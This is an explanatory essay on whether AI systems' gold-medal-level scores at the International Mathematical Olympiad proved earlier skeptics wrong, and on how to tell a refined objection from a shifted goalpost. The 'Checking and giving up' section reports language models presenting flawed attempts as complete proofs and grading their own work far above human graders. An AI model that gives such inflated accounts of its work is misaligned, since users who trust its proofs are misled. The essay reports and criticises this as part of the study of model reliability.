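# Was AI's Mathematical Olympiad gold the milestone skeptics had meant?

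## What is the Mathematical Olympiad, and what have AI systems scored there?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries work on the same six problems. In July 2025, two artificial intelligence (AI) systems, built by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, scored high enough to earn a human contestant a gold medal. The organizers describe the problems on the IMO website as requiring "exceptional mathematical insight and creativity", which some skeptics of AI had held that machines lacked. After the result, some of them conceded the point. Others replied that a contest for teenagers had never been the right test, or that the machines had not taken it on the agreed terms. Several of these replies depend on details of the contest, such as who marks the answers and how the organizers set the score needed for gold.

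### The contest and its medals

Romania hosted the first IMO in 1959, with seven countries taking part. Each country now sends up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet enrolled at a university. They sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. The IMO's *Regulations* allow only writing and drawing instruments, such as rulers and compasses, and ban calculators, tables and books.

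The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). They do not require calculus, according to Art of Problem Solving's *International Mathematical Olympiad*, a reference page for competition students, though a contestant may use more advanced mathematics in a proof. Countries propose the problems, which should be new and unused in any other competition. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a jury of team leaders picks six. The problems usually get harder within each day, so problems 3 and 6 are normally the hardest.

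A contestant has to hand in a proof, meaning a complete argument that the answer is right. Each problem is scored from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. Markers give partial credit sparingly. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), by Evan Chen, who helped mark both contests, describes the marking procedure, which the IMO calls coordination. Before the exam, the organizers write a marking scheme for each problem, listing the typical kinds of partial progress and what each is worth. Afterwards, a team's leaders and the host country's markers assess the same scripts separately, then meet to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the case goes up the hierarchy and can reach the whole jury. The IMO's own markers have graded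 only some of the AI results.

Medals depend on rank. The regulations limit them to half the contestants, unless two thirds of the jury votes for more. They also set a target ratio of roughly 1:2:3 for gold, silver and bronze, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Joseph Myers, 2026) reports that since 2015 the jury has voted on the medal boundaries using charts that show how many medals each option would produce, but not the scores the options correspond to.

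The score needed for gold depends on the exam and on the students who take it. The IMO's *Results* table gives a gold cutoff of 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives 29 again for 2026. One British student won gold that year with four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem, a total that would have earned silver in 2025. "Gold-medal standard" means only that an AI system's score reached that year's cutoff for human contestants, and AI systems receive no medals.

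### Prose proofs and formal proofs

The AI systems that have attempted these problems write two kinds of proof. A prose proof, the kind students write, mixes ordinary sentences with symbols, and someone has to read it to decide whether it is right. The systems that write prose proofs are large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and are also used in chatbots. A formal proof is written in a computer language so strict that a program, usually Lean for olympiad problems, can check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a drawback of each kind. People have written very little formal mathematics for a system to learn from. Far more prose is available, but a model that has learned from it can produce steps that look plausible and are false. Lean rules out false steps, but it does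 not establish that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem, so the translation from English into Lean must be checked separately.

### The scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. They earned full marks on four problems and no marks on the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem on the paper, which only five of the 609 students solved.

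The conditions were very different from those in the exam hall. People translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems could start. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved its problem in 19 seconds, but other solutions took up to three days. During that time AlphaProof kept training by proving variations of the contest problems and learning from those proofs until it could solve the original. The results were marked under the IMO's scoring rules by Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected that year's problems. The systems missed gold by one point, but their score of 28 would have been enough in 2015, 2017 or 2021, when the cutoff was lower.

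A year later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think model and an experimental model that OpenAI had not released wrote their proofs in prose. Each produced correct proofs for problems 1 to 5 and scored nothing on problem 6, for a total of 35 points. OpenAI's model gave no answer to problem 6, as two of its developers confirmed in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

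IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points in a statement carried by the newspaper Dawn. OpenAI had three former IMO medalists grade its answers and published the proofs online. The organizers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had intervened, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. The exam conditions were also disputed.

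Of the 630 students in 2025, 26 scored higher than the AI systems, including five with a perfect 42. Another 46 tied the systems at 35. Giving gold to one in twelve students would have meant about 52 medals, but the jury could not separate students with the same score, so it could award 26 golds or 72, but no number in between. It chose 72, which put the cutoff at 35. If the cutoff had been 36, the systems' five solutions would have been worth silver.

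The exam was also uneven in difficulty. The gold cutoff was 35, and none since 1995 had been higher, which suggests that strong students found most of the problems manageable. Problem 6 was much harder. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2025) report in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that six students solved it, 45 got one point and ten got between 2 and 5. Roughly nine students in ten therefore got zero on it, as the AI systems did. A very good contestant, human or AI, was likely to score 35 that year.

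Publicly available models were far below this level in July 2025. Davis and Marcus cite a test by MathArena, a project that runs models on recent competitions. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 13 points on the same exam, below the 19 needed for bronze.

Two Chinese companies' AI systems scored full marks in 2026: Celia, from the electronics maker Huawei, and dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. Dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of three models in its family and still in beta, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The contest, in Shanghai, drew a record 666 students on 117 teams, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven students also had perfect scores, though the lower cutoff suggests that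 leading students found this paper harder than the previous one.

*AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story published by GMA News, gives the fullest account of the marking. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said its rules for the run barred any human intervention and that the IMO's organizers graded its answers. The story reports Huawei's announcement about Celia but does not say who marked Celia's answers.

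Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also reported perfect scores of 42 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math after giving them the six problems. The marker is again unnamed in the story. That matters least for Axiom Math, a startup whose system, AxiomProver, works in Lean. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how researchers give the system a problem in ordinary language, which it translates into Lean before developing a proof that a program can check. Two years earlier, people had translated the problems for AlphaProof. Someone still needs to check that the translation is faithful, but that is much less work than checking pages of argument.

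Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports a second test of public models in more detail. Cline, which sells a coding tool, says it ran eight models on the 2026 problems. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, graded each proof without being told which model wrote it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled any differences between their grades. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 35. Three more models scored 30, which was also above the gold cutoff. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost 12 cents for its best run. The weakest of the eight scored 16, which was both the bronze cutoff and the median score among the students.

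These totals are generous because Cline's staff ran every model several times and kept the best mark on each problem. In the more usual practice, called best-of-n, a system produces several solutions and submits the one it judges best before any are marked. A student submits only one script. Scores also vary between tests: Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's and 35 in Cline's, a difference of one full problem, though both are well above the gold cutoff of 29. The 12-cent gold clears the cutoff by a single point, so it could have missed gold with a stricter marker or an unluckier run. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score is better supported, since Cline points to other groups that got the same result under different settings.

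### What the 2025 score was worth

Few people doubted that the five proofs from each system in 2025 were correct, but people disagreed about how much that mattered. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the result "may end up looking like a moon-landing moment for AI". He was impressed by the kind of system that had achieved it. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, he described the model as "a next-word prediction machine", working without tools, that had produced "genuinely creative proofs" for hard and novel problems.

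Davis, a computer scientist, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author, found the score "awfully impressive" but called the moon-landing comparison "simply preposterous". They saw the result as a very good grade on one test, a tie for 27th place in a contest for school students. They said the skills that olympiad problems call for are "far from the most important skills in original math research".

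Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) also plays down the result, but on the grounds that the year's problems happened to be a poor test. The five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had managed, so the contest had little chance of revealing a new ability. Perfect scores in 2026, on an exam that strong students found harder, partly address this objection, but not Davis and Marcus's, which would apply to any olympiad, whatever the score.

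## What had skeptics said before the 2025 result?

Whether the gold-medal scores of July 2025 proved a skeptic wrong depends on what the skeptic had claimed. The scores disproved the claim that no machine would ever solve olympiad problems. A skeptic who said in 2020 that the AI of the time could not solve them was probably right, and the 2025 result does not change that. Claims about large language models are harder to judge, because both gold-level systems were language models and some critics had argued that such models had a basic flaw that better versions would share.

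### The "flash of insight"

In September 2020, Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* said that solving an IMO problem often takes "a flash of insight", a first step that "today's AI finds hard — if not impossible". The writer didn't attribute this claim to anyone, and it applied only to the AI of the time.

The writer's example of such a step was Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The result's prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list can be complete. Once someone has thought of multiplying the primes and adding 1, the rest is routine. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won an IMO gold medal in 1987, told the magazine, "You cannot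 get computers to get that idea," to which the writer added, "At least, not yet."

Buzzard was talking about a theorem from 300 BCE, not a contest problem. (His remark is hard to test now because Euclid's proof is in countless textbooks, and a language model that reproduces it may only have memorized it.) Later in the same article, Buzzard described a way around the difficulty. A computer might produce "thousands and thousands of ideas" and reject them until it "stumbles on the right one", and then "maybe we can do the IMO Grand Challenge". The Grand Challenge was a project to build an AI system that wins gold, and Buzzard was on the team. Four years later, AlphaProof searched for proofs in roughly this way.

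Buzzard's teammates were just as modest about their progress. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that if it entered that year's contest "we'd probably get a zero". Lean's library still lacked some of the concepts in the problems. Daniel Selsam, a founder of the project, thought mathematics was much harder for a machine than Go, because a Go player knows the rules and looks for the best move, while a mathematician first has to "find the best game". These engineers had reasons to expect a long job, but none of those reasons implied that it was impossible, and they had signed up to do it themselves.

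### Did anyone say "never"?

Buzzard had once been more dismissive. Leonardo de Moura announced the project on the Lean users' forum in *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019). Buzzard replied that he had "just laughed" when the question came up at a conference that April, thinking that "clearly computers are a million miles from this". By September he was less sure. Forum members had written some IMO solutions in Lean, and a few had turned out to be very simple. An algorithm for geometry problems already existed in Coq, another proof-checking program. Selsam had also suggested to him that machine learning could find the short, ingenious proofs that many olympiad inequalities need. Buzzard still called gold "a very very lofty ambition", but he would not have been surprised to see a Lean program solve the occasional problem.

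Geometry did come early. The London Institute's *AI at the Olympiad* reports that Google DeepMind's first AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. It also quotes Mikhail Burtsev, one of the institute's scientists, saying that discovering new mathematics would be the "steeper challenge". In February 2025, Buzzard predicted in Scientific American's *Google's AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math* that computers would soon earn a perfect score at the IMO, which is more than gold requires, though he thought research mathematics was a good deal further off. Five months later, the two gold-level systems each fell one problem short of a perfect score. Quoting only his sentence about Euclid makes it look as if the result refuted him, when he had forecast it.

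Named skeptics who said outright that AI would never win gold are harder to find. In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets created a $10 million prize fund for AI systems that could read olympiad problems as students do and write proofs a human panel could mark. In the Lean forum thread *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, David Renshaw (2023) welcomed the prize partly because "there are lot of people saying that it's just never going to happen". He wanted "to prove those people wrong", but he did not name any.

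Renshaw had probably heard people say this, but Renshaw's account is second-hand and doesn't name them, so it is unclear what they meant. They might have been denying that any machine could win gold, or only that anyone would do it with a publicly shared model, as the prize required. We also can't ask them whether they changed their minds after AlphaProof's silver-level score in 2024.

Some people on the forum certainly had. In June 2025 Andy Jiang (2025), in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, expected a high score from Google. Patrick Massot, another member, reported that Google DeepMind's team was not interested in competing, because gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. (Massot allowed that this could be a bluff.)

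### Marcus and Davis on language models

Gary Marcus used the word "never" about language models in general. In July 2024, days after Google DeepMind announced its silver-level score, Marcus (2024) compared a language model to a multiplication table in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. A table that stops at 12 × 12 is no help with 13 × 14. Marcus conceded that language models generalize a little better but said they do best on questions close to ones they have seen. They multiply four-digit numbers more accurately than six-digit ones. They can also get altered riddles wrong. In one variant of an old puzzle about a doctor and a patient, the patient's mother is dead, but ChatGPT still gave the stock answer that the doctor is the mother.

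Marcus concluded that language models "are simply never going to work reliably", and thought the deepest reason might be that they "literally can't sanity-check their own work". He therefore saw a choice between abandoning them and building them into larger systems in which hand-written logical software checks their work. He had argued for decades for such hybrids, which he calls neurosymbolic. AlphaProof, which pairs a language model with the proof checker Lean, was a good example. Marcus praised it but complained that people had to translate the problems first.

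Marcus was making a claim about which design would work, not denying that machines could have mathematical insight. He was delighted that a machine had nearly won gold. The 2025 result challenges his claim more than it challenges anything in the Quanta article. The word "reliably" makes the claim somewhat easier to defend, since a system can write five correct proofs and still fail a riddle a month later. The claim about checking is harder to defend, because an olympiad proof offers many chances for error and each system turned in five complete ones. That would be strange for systems that had no way to catch their own errors, unless they had a great many tries.

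Ernest Davis, Marcus's frequent co-author, had pointed to a different weakness. In *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, Davis (2023) reported that no AI system could reliably solve word problems that combine elementary mathematics with everyday knowledge. He thought this would matter for applied mathematics but was unsure whether it would matter for pure research. Olympiad problems require almost no everyday knowledge, so the paper gives no reason to expect machines to fail at them.

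Davis addressed insight more directly in an undated poem, *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*, about Google DeepMind's medal-level pair of systems. He noted that mathematicians often speak of "intuition", admitted that nobody has a good theory of what it is, and found "no sign it's been attained by any such machine". He declined to guess how long humans would stay ahead: "Forever? For a century? A decade? Maybe less?" Davis took for granted that a machine could win medals, but argued that it could still lack what a mathematician has.

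By February 2025, AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems set since 2000, or 84%, compared with 81.8% for the average gold medalist. That month, in *AlphaGeometry2*, Davis and Marcus called this "a very impressive accomplishment" but objected to Google DeepMind's description of some of the solutions as showing "superhuman creativity". They accepted that the solutions were ingenious and that some were apparently new, but doubted that this made them "creative" and not "merely novel or different".

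That is the least satisfactory of their objections, because they did not say what would separate a creative solution from a merely novel one. Without such a test, no solution could count against them. Their other complaints in the same post were much easier to check. When software had to translate the problems from English, the number the system could solve fell to 30 at most. Its formal language also could not express many geometry questions that a strong high-school student would answer easily. Engineers could fix both faults, and everyone could see whether they had.

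### Proof or Bluff?

The best evidence against language models came in March 2025, four months before the IMO. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave six leading models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same six-problem, 42-point format as the IMO. They tested the models within hours of the problems' release, so the solutions could not have been in the training data. Each model tried each problem four times, for a total of 144 proofs.

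Four graders, who had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one, marked the proofs. Two of them marked each proof independently, without knowing which model had written it. The USAMO doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the team built its own from solutions its graders had verified.

DeepSeek's R1 came first with an average of 2.0 points out of 42. OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 and cost about $203 to run. No proof earned full marks. Models of the same generation were matching top students on contests that require only a numerical answer. The study suggests this was possible because models often checked a pattern in a few small cases and then asserted that it always held, which can produce the right number without proving anything.

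Petrov and colleagues reported a "lack of creativity" in the models. Their graders sorted the first error in each failed proof into four classes, and a "creativity" error was a fundamentally wrong strategy that the model chose because it could not find the right one. In Problem 3, for example, which was a game between two players, Alice and Bob, most models argued that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy. Models also tended to repeat the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Flawed logic was a more common failure than lack of creativity, and the team concluded that "current LLMs are inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks".

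The study's conclusion was about "current" models, and a newer one soon scored much higher. Petrov and colleagues posted the first version on March 27. By April 2, a member of the Lean forum had reported that Google's new Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% on the same test, five times the previous best. A later version of the study covered eleven models, the best of which reached about 30%, or 12.6 points. The team still wrote of "severe limitations" and said substantial advances would be necessary. The gold-level scores followed in July.

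The study described publicly available models and was still roughly right about them in July, when the best of them fell short of bronze on the IMO problems, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction. It could not show what the companies had in private. Oliver Nash, a member of the Lean forum, pointed out that USAMO problems are so hard that a test built on them can hardly distinguish a weak system from a fairly good one, and that many capable mathematicians without olympiad training would also do dismally.

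In the later version, nine of the models' 44 attempts at the geometry problem were correct. All nine used long algebraic calculations, and none used the kind of geometric idea that makes such a problem short. A critic could accept those proofs as valid and still say that the models had shown no insight, so correct answers were never going to settle the matter for everyone.

### Checking and giving up

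People drew two arguments from the study that were more vulnerable than the study itself. One was about the need for programs like Lean. Floris van Doorn (2025), in *Proof or Bluff*, a forum thread named after the paper, took the scores as support for his view that complicated mathematical reasoning needs "a trusted verifier" such as Lean. Buzzard agreed, calling it "a necessary tool to move these things beyond where they are now", and contrasted the dismal prose proofs with AlphaProof's success in Lean.

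The July result contradicted this more plainly than it contradicted any claim about insight. OpenAI's model worked without tools, as Scientific American reported, and both gold-level systems wrote their proofs in prose. Van Doorn himself had wondered in the same message how strong the argument was, since new techniques might produce much better results.

The other argument was roughly about honesty. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Davis and Marcus were worried because the models presented every failed attempt as a finished proof. The low scores themselves did not trouble them. They wrote that many professional mathematicians have to work hard on USAMO questions, and that a poor showing "is not in itself a shameful result". A human contestant usually knows when they haven't found a solution, but someone who asks a language model for a proof may get a plausible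 one with a gap in it and trust it.

Their example came from Lucas Nestler, an AI researcher who had accused the study's team of faking its results. As evidence, he had posted a proof of problem 2 by OpenAI's o3 model, but that proof was also invalid. The study had found a similar weakness in models used as graders. Even with a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. Davis and Marcus later added a second study, by Mahdavi and colleagues, which found that models often failed to tell correct reasoning from clearly flawed reasoning.

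Davis and Marcus exempted AlphaProof from their criticism because Lean would reject a false proof. For language models, they thought the important challenge was getting the models to say "I give up" when they could not solve a problem, rather than solving more USAMO problems. They had seen no evidence that better prompts would help. About three and a half months later, in July, OpenAI's unreleased model gave no answer to problem 6 of the Olympiad. This was what Davis and Marcus had asked for, though one blank answer from one model is far from a general solution.

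### New ideas in research

Some remarks from the months before the contest look like claims about the olympiad when quoted alone. In May 2025, Anh Nguyễn asked the Lean forum in *Current state of AI for Mathematics and what could come* what stood between AI and mathematical research. Buzzard answered that humans sometimes have "decisive new mathematical ideas" and that nobody had yet observed a machine having one. He explicitly set contests aside, since IMO problems are "born solved", and stressed that he was describing the present. Nguyễn proposed giving a model only the mathematics that existed before Évariste Galois, the founder of a major branch of algebra, and seeing whether it invents Galois's theory. This test fits Buzzard's old remark about Euclid better than any olympiad does.

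Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, made a similar point in June. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, he discussed Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Tao said that a language model of the day might at best propose the right idea as one of hundreds, and that it could take months to discover that the others were dead ends. Buzzard's 2020 suggestion, to generate thousands of ideas and reject the bad ones, works only if the bad ones can be rejected quickly. They usually can be on a problem that a student can finish in an afternoon, so Tao's doubt has little bearing on the IMO.

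### How many had ruled out gold?

None of the people named here had said that a machine could never win olympiad gold, though others may have said it in conversation, as Renshaw's remark suggests. Buzzard came closest with his laugh in April 2019, but he softened his view within five months. The line about a flash of insight was one journalist's summary, and it applied only to the AI of 2020.

Six more statements about machines and olympiad problems described the systems of their time: Buzzard's laugh, de Moura's zero, Davis's verses, Davis and Marcus's comments on AlphaGeometry 2 and on the USAMO scores, and the verdict of Petrov and colleagues. Only two claims went further, and neither was about insight. Marcus said that language models would never be reliable because they cannot check their own work, and van Doorn and Buzzard said that progress needed a verifier such as Lean.

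## How can a refined objection be told from a shifted goalpost?

Shifting a goalpost means replacing a stated test with a harder one after a machine has passed it, without admitting that the earlier claim failed. Few of the named people who doubted machines before July 2025 had stated a test that a machine would have to pass, so the rest had no goalpost to shift. It is harder to judge people who named something definite, saw a machine do it, and then said that the real difficulty lay elsewhere. Some of them are dodging. Others have a refined objection, which means they make a narrower claim based on reasons they gave before the result, admit what they got wrong, and name a new test that the claim could fail. The two can sound identical in a one-line newspaper quotation.

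### The AI effect

The complaint about moving goalposts is decades old. In his *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates his version to about 1970. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version is a joke about a research field, whereas Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore need another name for anything a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do. Others later called this tendency the AI effect.

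Alan Turing made a similar observation in 1952, quoted by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2014) in *Turing's Three Senses of “Emotional”*. He said that if we could see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we would regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. Proudfoot takes Turing to have held that intelligence is partly a matter of how an observer responds, as color and beauty arguably are. On that view, someone who stops calling a chess program intelligent after learning how it works isn't necessarily cheating, because their response has changed and the word partly depended on it. Intelligence still isn't just a matter of taste, since Turing thought that the properties of the thing itself counted too, and philosophers who defend such views usually appeal to normal observers in normal conditions. The view also doesn't help someone who has named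 a definite test, because whether a machine passed an exam doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it.

Psychologists have since tried to produce the AI effect in experiments. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University listed 20 human attributes, ten they thought AI shared, such as using logic and doing computations, and ten they thought distinctively human, such as humor, morality and relationships. They first checked the division with 200 people, who saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the others. Then about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who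 had read about trees did.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that these readers would play down the attributes humans share with AI, but the readers didn't. In a summary published by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the two researchers report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants: people gave more weight to the attributes AI lacked, but no less to the ones it had. This is a rather mild form of goalpost shifting. Someone who says that humor matters more than they used to think, and that logic matters just as much as before, has added a criterion without dropping one.

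Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, found the demotion that Santoro and Monin had looked for. They ran three experiments with 920 Chinese participants on "agency", meaning abilities such as planning, communication and thought. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, and 80 read nothing. All of them then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those told that robots were highly capable, 5.20 among those told that they were not, and 5.01 among those who read nothing. The first average was 0.46 standard deviations below the last, which means that the average person told that robots were highly capable gave lower ratings than about two thirds of those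 who read nothing.

That is a moderate effect, but the scale makes it hard to interpret. Someone who has just learned that robots plan and communicate well has good reason to move their answer toward the robots' end, whatever they think about humans. The second experiment, with 350 people, tested whether the effect came from a feeling of threat, meaning a sense that the line between humans and machines was blurring. By the study's figures, it accounted for about a fifth of the effect (0.08 points of 0.42). In the third, the researchers altered the feeling directly by telling people either that robots' behavior showed humanlike agency or that it rested on fundamentally different mechanisms. The ratings differed by only 0.21 points.

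Unlike Santoro and Monin, Xu and colleagues found no rise in the importance of feelings and personality. They suggest that this was because everyone in their second experiment had read about some kind of robot, while Santoro and Monin compared AI with trees. There was also little room for a rise, since both groups already rated these traits above 6 out of 7. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) found that people exposed to language models considered mental attributes less unique to humans than before, so they seem to have conceded the point.

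So the AI effect is probably real in some form, though the experiments give conflicting evidence about which. They can't show that any particular skeptic shifted the goalposts, because Santoro and Monin, like Xu and colleagues, compared the average ratings of groups who had read different things. No participant named a test in advance, watched a machine pass it, and then had to comment on it.

A motive to shift the goalposts also does not prove that an argument is bad. Turing thought some objections to machine intelligence, such as an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals, were "purely emotional" and did not need refuting. But Proudfoot points out that Turing carefully considered an objection based on Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, and did not think it irrational. Someone who hates the idea of a thinking machine can make either kind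 of objection, and the second kind still needs an answer.

### Five tests

It is more useful to look at what a person said before and after the result, and to ask five things:

1. Did the same person state the reason before the result?
2. Does the person concede what the result refuted?
3. Does the new claim follow from the old reason?
4. Does it name a result that would refute it?
5. Does the person apply the same standard to humans?

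Suppose a driving instructor named Ruth says no self-driving car will ever pass the driving test, because a computer can't guess what a pedestrian is about to do. When a car passes, she says, "I was wrong. But it took the test at dawn on empty streets, so it never had to guess what a pedestrian would do. If it drives past a school at closing time, the examiner will have to brake." This is about as good as a refined objection gets, though it is easy to spoil.

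Ruth's reason would be weaker if she had said only that no car would ever pass, and had brought up pedestrians the day after one did. Any success leaves countless things that the machine hasn't done, so someone looking for a reason afterwards can pick whichever one suits them. They can't have picked it that way if they gave the reason before the success. The same person must have given it, too. If a colleague had warned about pedestrians while Ruth was worrying about roundabouts, she could adopt the colleague's argument, but she would be changing her mind and should say so.

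This test is the easiest to fail in good faith, because people rarely write down all their reasons. A reason given late may still be right, but it has to be judged as a new claim, without credit carried over from the old one.

The demand for a concession follows from simple arithmetic about evidence. Say that before the test Ruth is 80% sure that cars can't read pedestrians, and gives the car a 30% chance of passing. If it fails, she will feel vindicated and go up to 92%. Then a pass has to bring her down to 52%, because her present belief must equal the average of her two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is: 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 52 = 80. She can't plan to count a failure in her favor and a pass as irrelevant. (Learning that the streets were empty may take her some of the way back up, but that is a second piece of evidence, and she has to produce it.)

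Ruth needs to concede only what the result refuted, her claim that no car would pass. She doesn't have to agree that cars can read pedestrians, and an opponent who insists on it is asking for too much. She also has to admit that she was wrong. Saying "Of course it passed, nobody ever doubted that" would be false, however generous it sounds, because she doubted it herself.

If Ruth replied instead that the car doesn't enjoy driving, she would have dropped her old reason, because enjoyment has nothing to do with pedestrians. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a subtler way of doing this in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue in which a teacher and students argue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Their theorem is that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then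 a student produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

One response is to say that the hollow cube was never a polyhedron. Lakatos called this "monster-barring", which means protecting a claim by redefining its terms whenever a counterexample turns up. The theorem survives, but nobody has learned anything about solids, and the next counterexample will need another definition. Someone who responds to each new success by saying that it wasn't *really* driving is doing the same thing.

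Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof. It begins by removing one face of the solid and stretching the rest flat, as if it were rubber. This is impossible with the hollow cube, because its surface comes in two separate pieces. So the proof had relied on an unstated condition, and the theorem holds for the solids that meet it. This narrows the claim, as monster-barring does, but here the new limit comes from the proof itself. Ruth's good reply works the same way. Her reason, which was about pedestrians, explains both why the car passed on empty streets and where she should expect it to fail.

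A claim can follow from an old reason even if no possible result could refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* calls Lakatos's later theory of science a radical revision of Karl Popper's way of separating science from non-science. Popper had stressed that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Lakatos thought this too simple, because scientists nearly always keep a good theory when it meets a counterexample and change some secondary assumption instead. According to an overview by LSE, where he taught, he held in his 1973 radio talk on science and pseudoscience that all theories face "an ocean of counterexamples" all the time. In his view, good theories stand out because they successfully predict surprising new facts, such as the return of Halley's comet.

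Lakatos allowed people to adjust a theory under pressure if the adjusted theory predicted something new and at least some of the new predictions came true. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers saved the theory by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Other astronomers then knew where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which was an equally respectable proposal but turned out to be wrong.

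Ruth's school gate is a prediction of this kind, because she gives a place, an hour and a sign of failure. "Real driving takes judgment" isn't a prediction, because it includes none of these. A speaker can also easily satisfy the letter of the test by naming a result they won't live to see, such as a century of driving without a scratch.

Lakatos's second condition helps reveal a problem that is easy to miss when judging one reply at a time. Suppose the car gets past the school. Ruth concedes again, explains that the children were all wearing bright uniforms, and predicts trouble outside a nightclub. The car manages that too, so she predicts trouble at a street market. Her replies are honest and her predictions are testable, but every prediction turns out to be wrong. After three or four failures, she still hasn't shifted any goalposts, but there is little reason to trust her next prediction.

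The last question is whether the objection would also disqualify people whom everyone accepts as competent. If it would, either it proves too much or the speaker must explain the difference. Some learners also take their driving test on quiet streets and get a license, so Ruth has to explain why that is enough for a teenager and not for a car. Monin complained to Simmons about people who dismiss each advance in AI as "just mimicry and pattern matching" and forget that humans also learn by imitation. Turing's remark about donkey-work raises the same problem for anyone who thinks that a visible mechanism rules out thought, since he was talking about a brain.

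Sometimes a double standard has a reason behind it. Ruth can make the checkable claim that every teenager has spent years as a pedestrian, so an examiner can take the knowledge this gives them for granted, but nobody can assume that a car has it.

By definition, a person who drops a failed claim without admitting it has shifted the goalposts, so the concession matters most in judging that charge. The named result matters most in deciding whether the new claim is worth anyone's time. None of the five questions settles whether the new claim is true, since Ruth could behave badly about the driving test and still be right about the school.

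### When a test measures less than people thought

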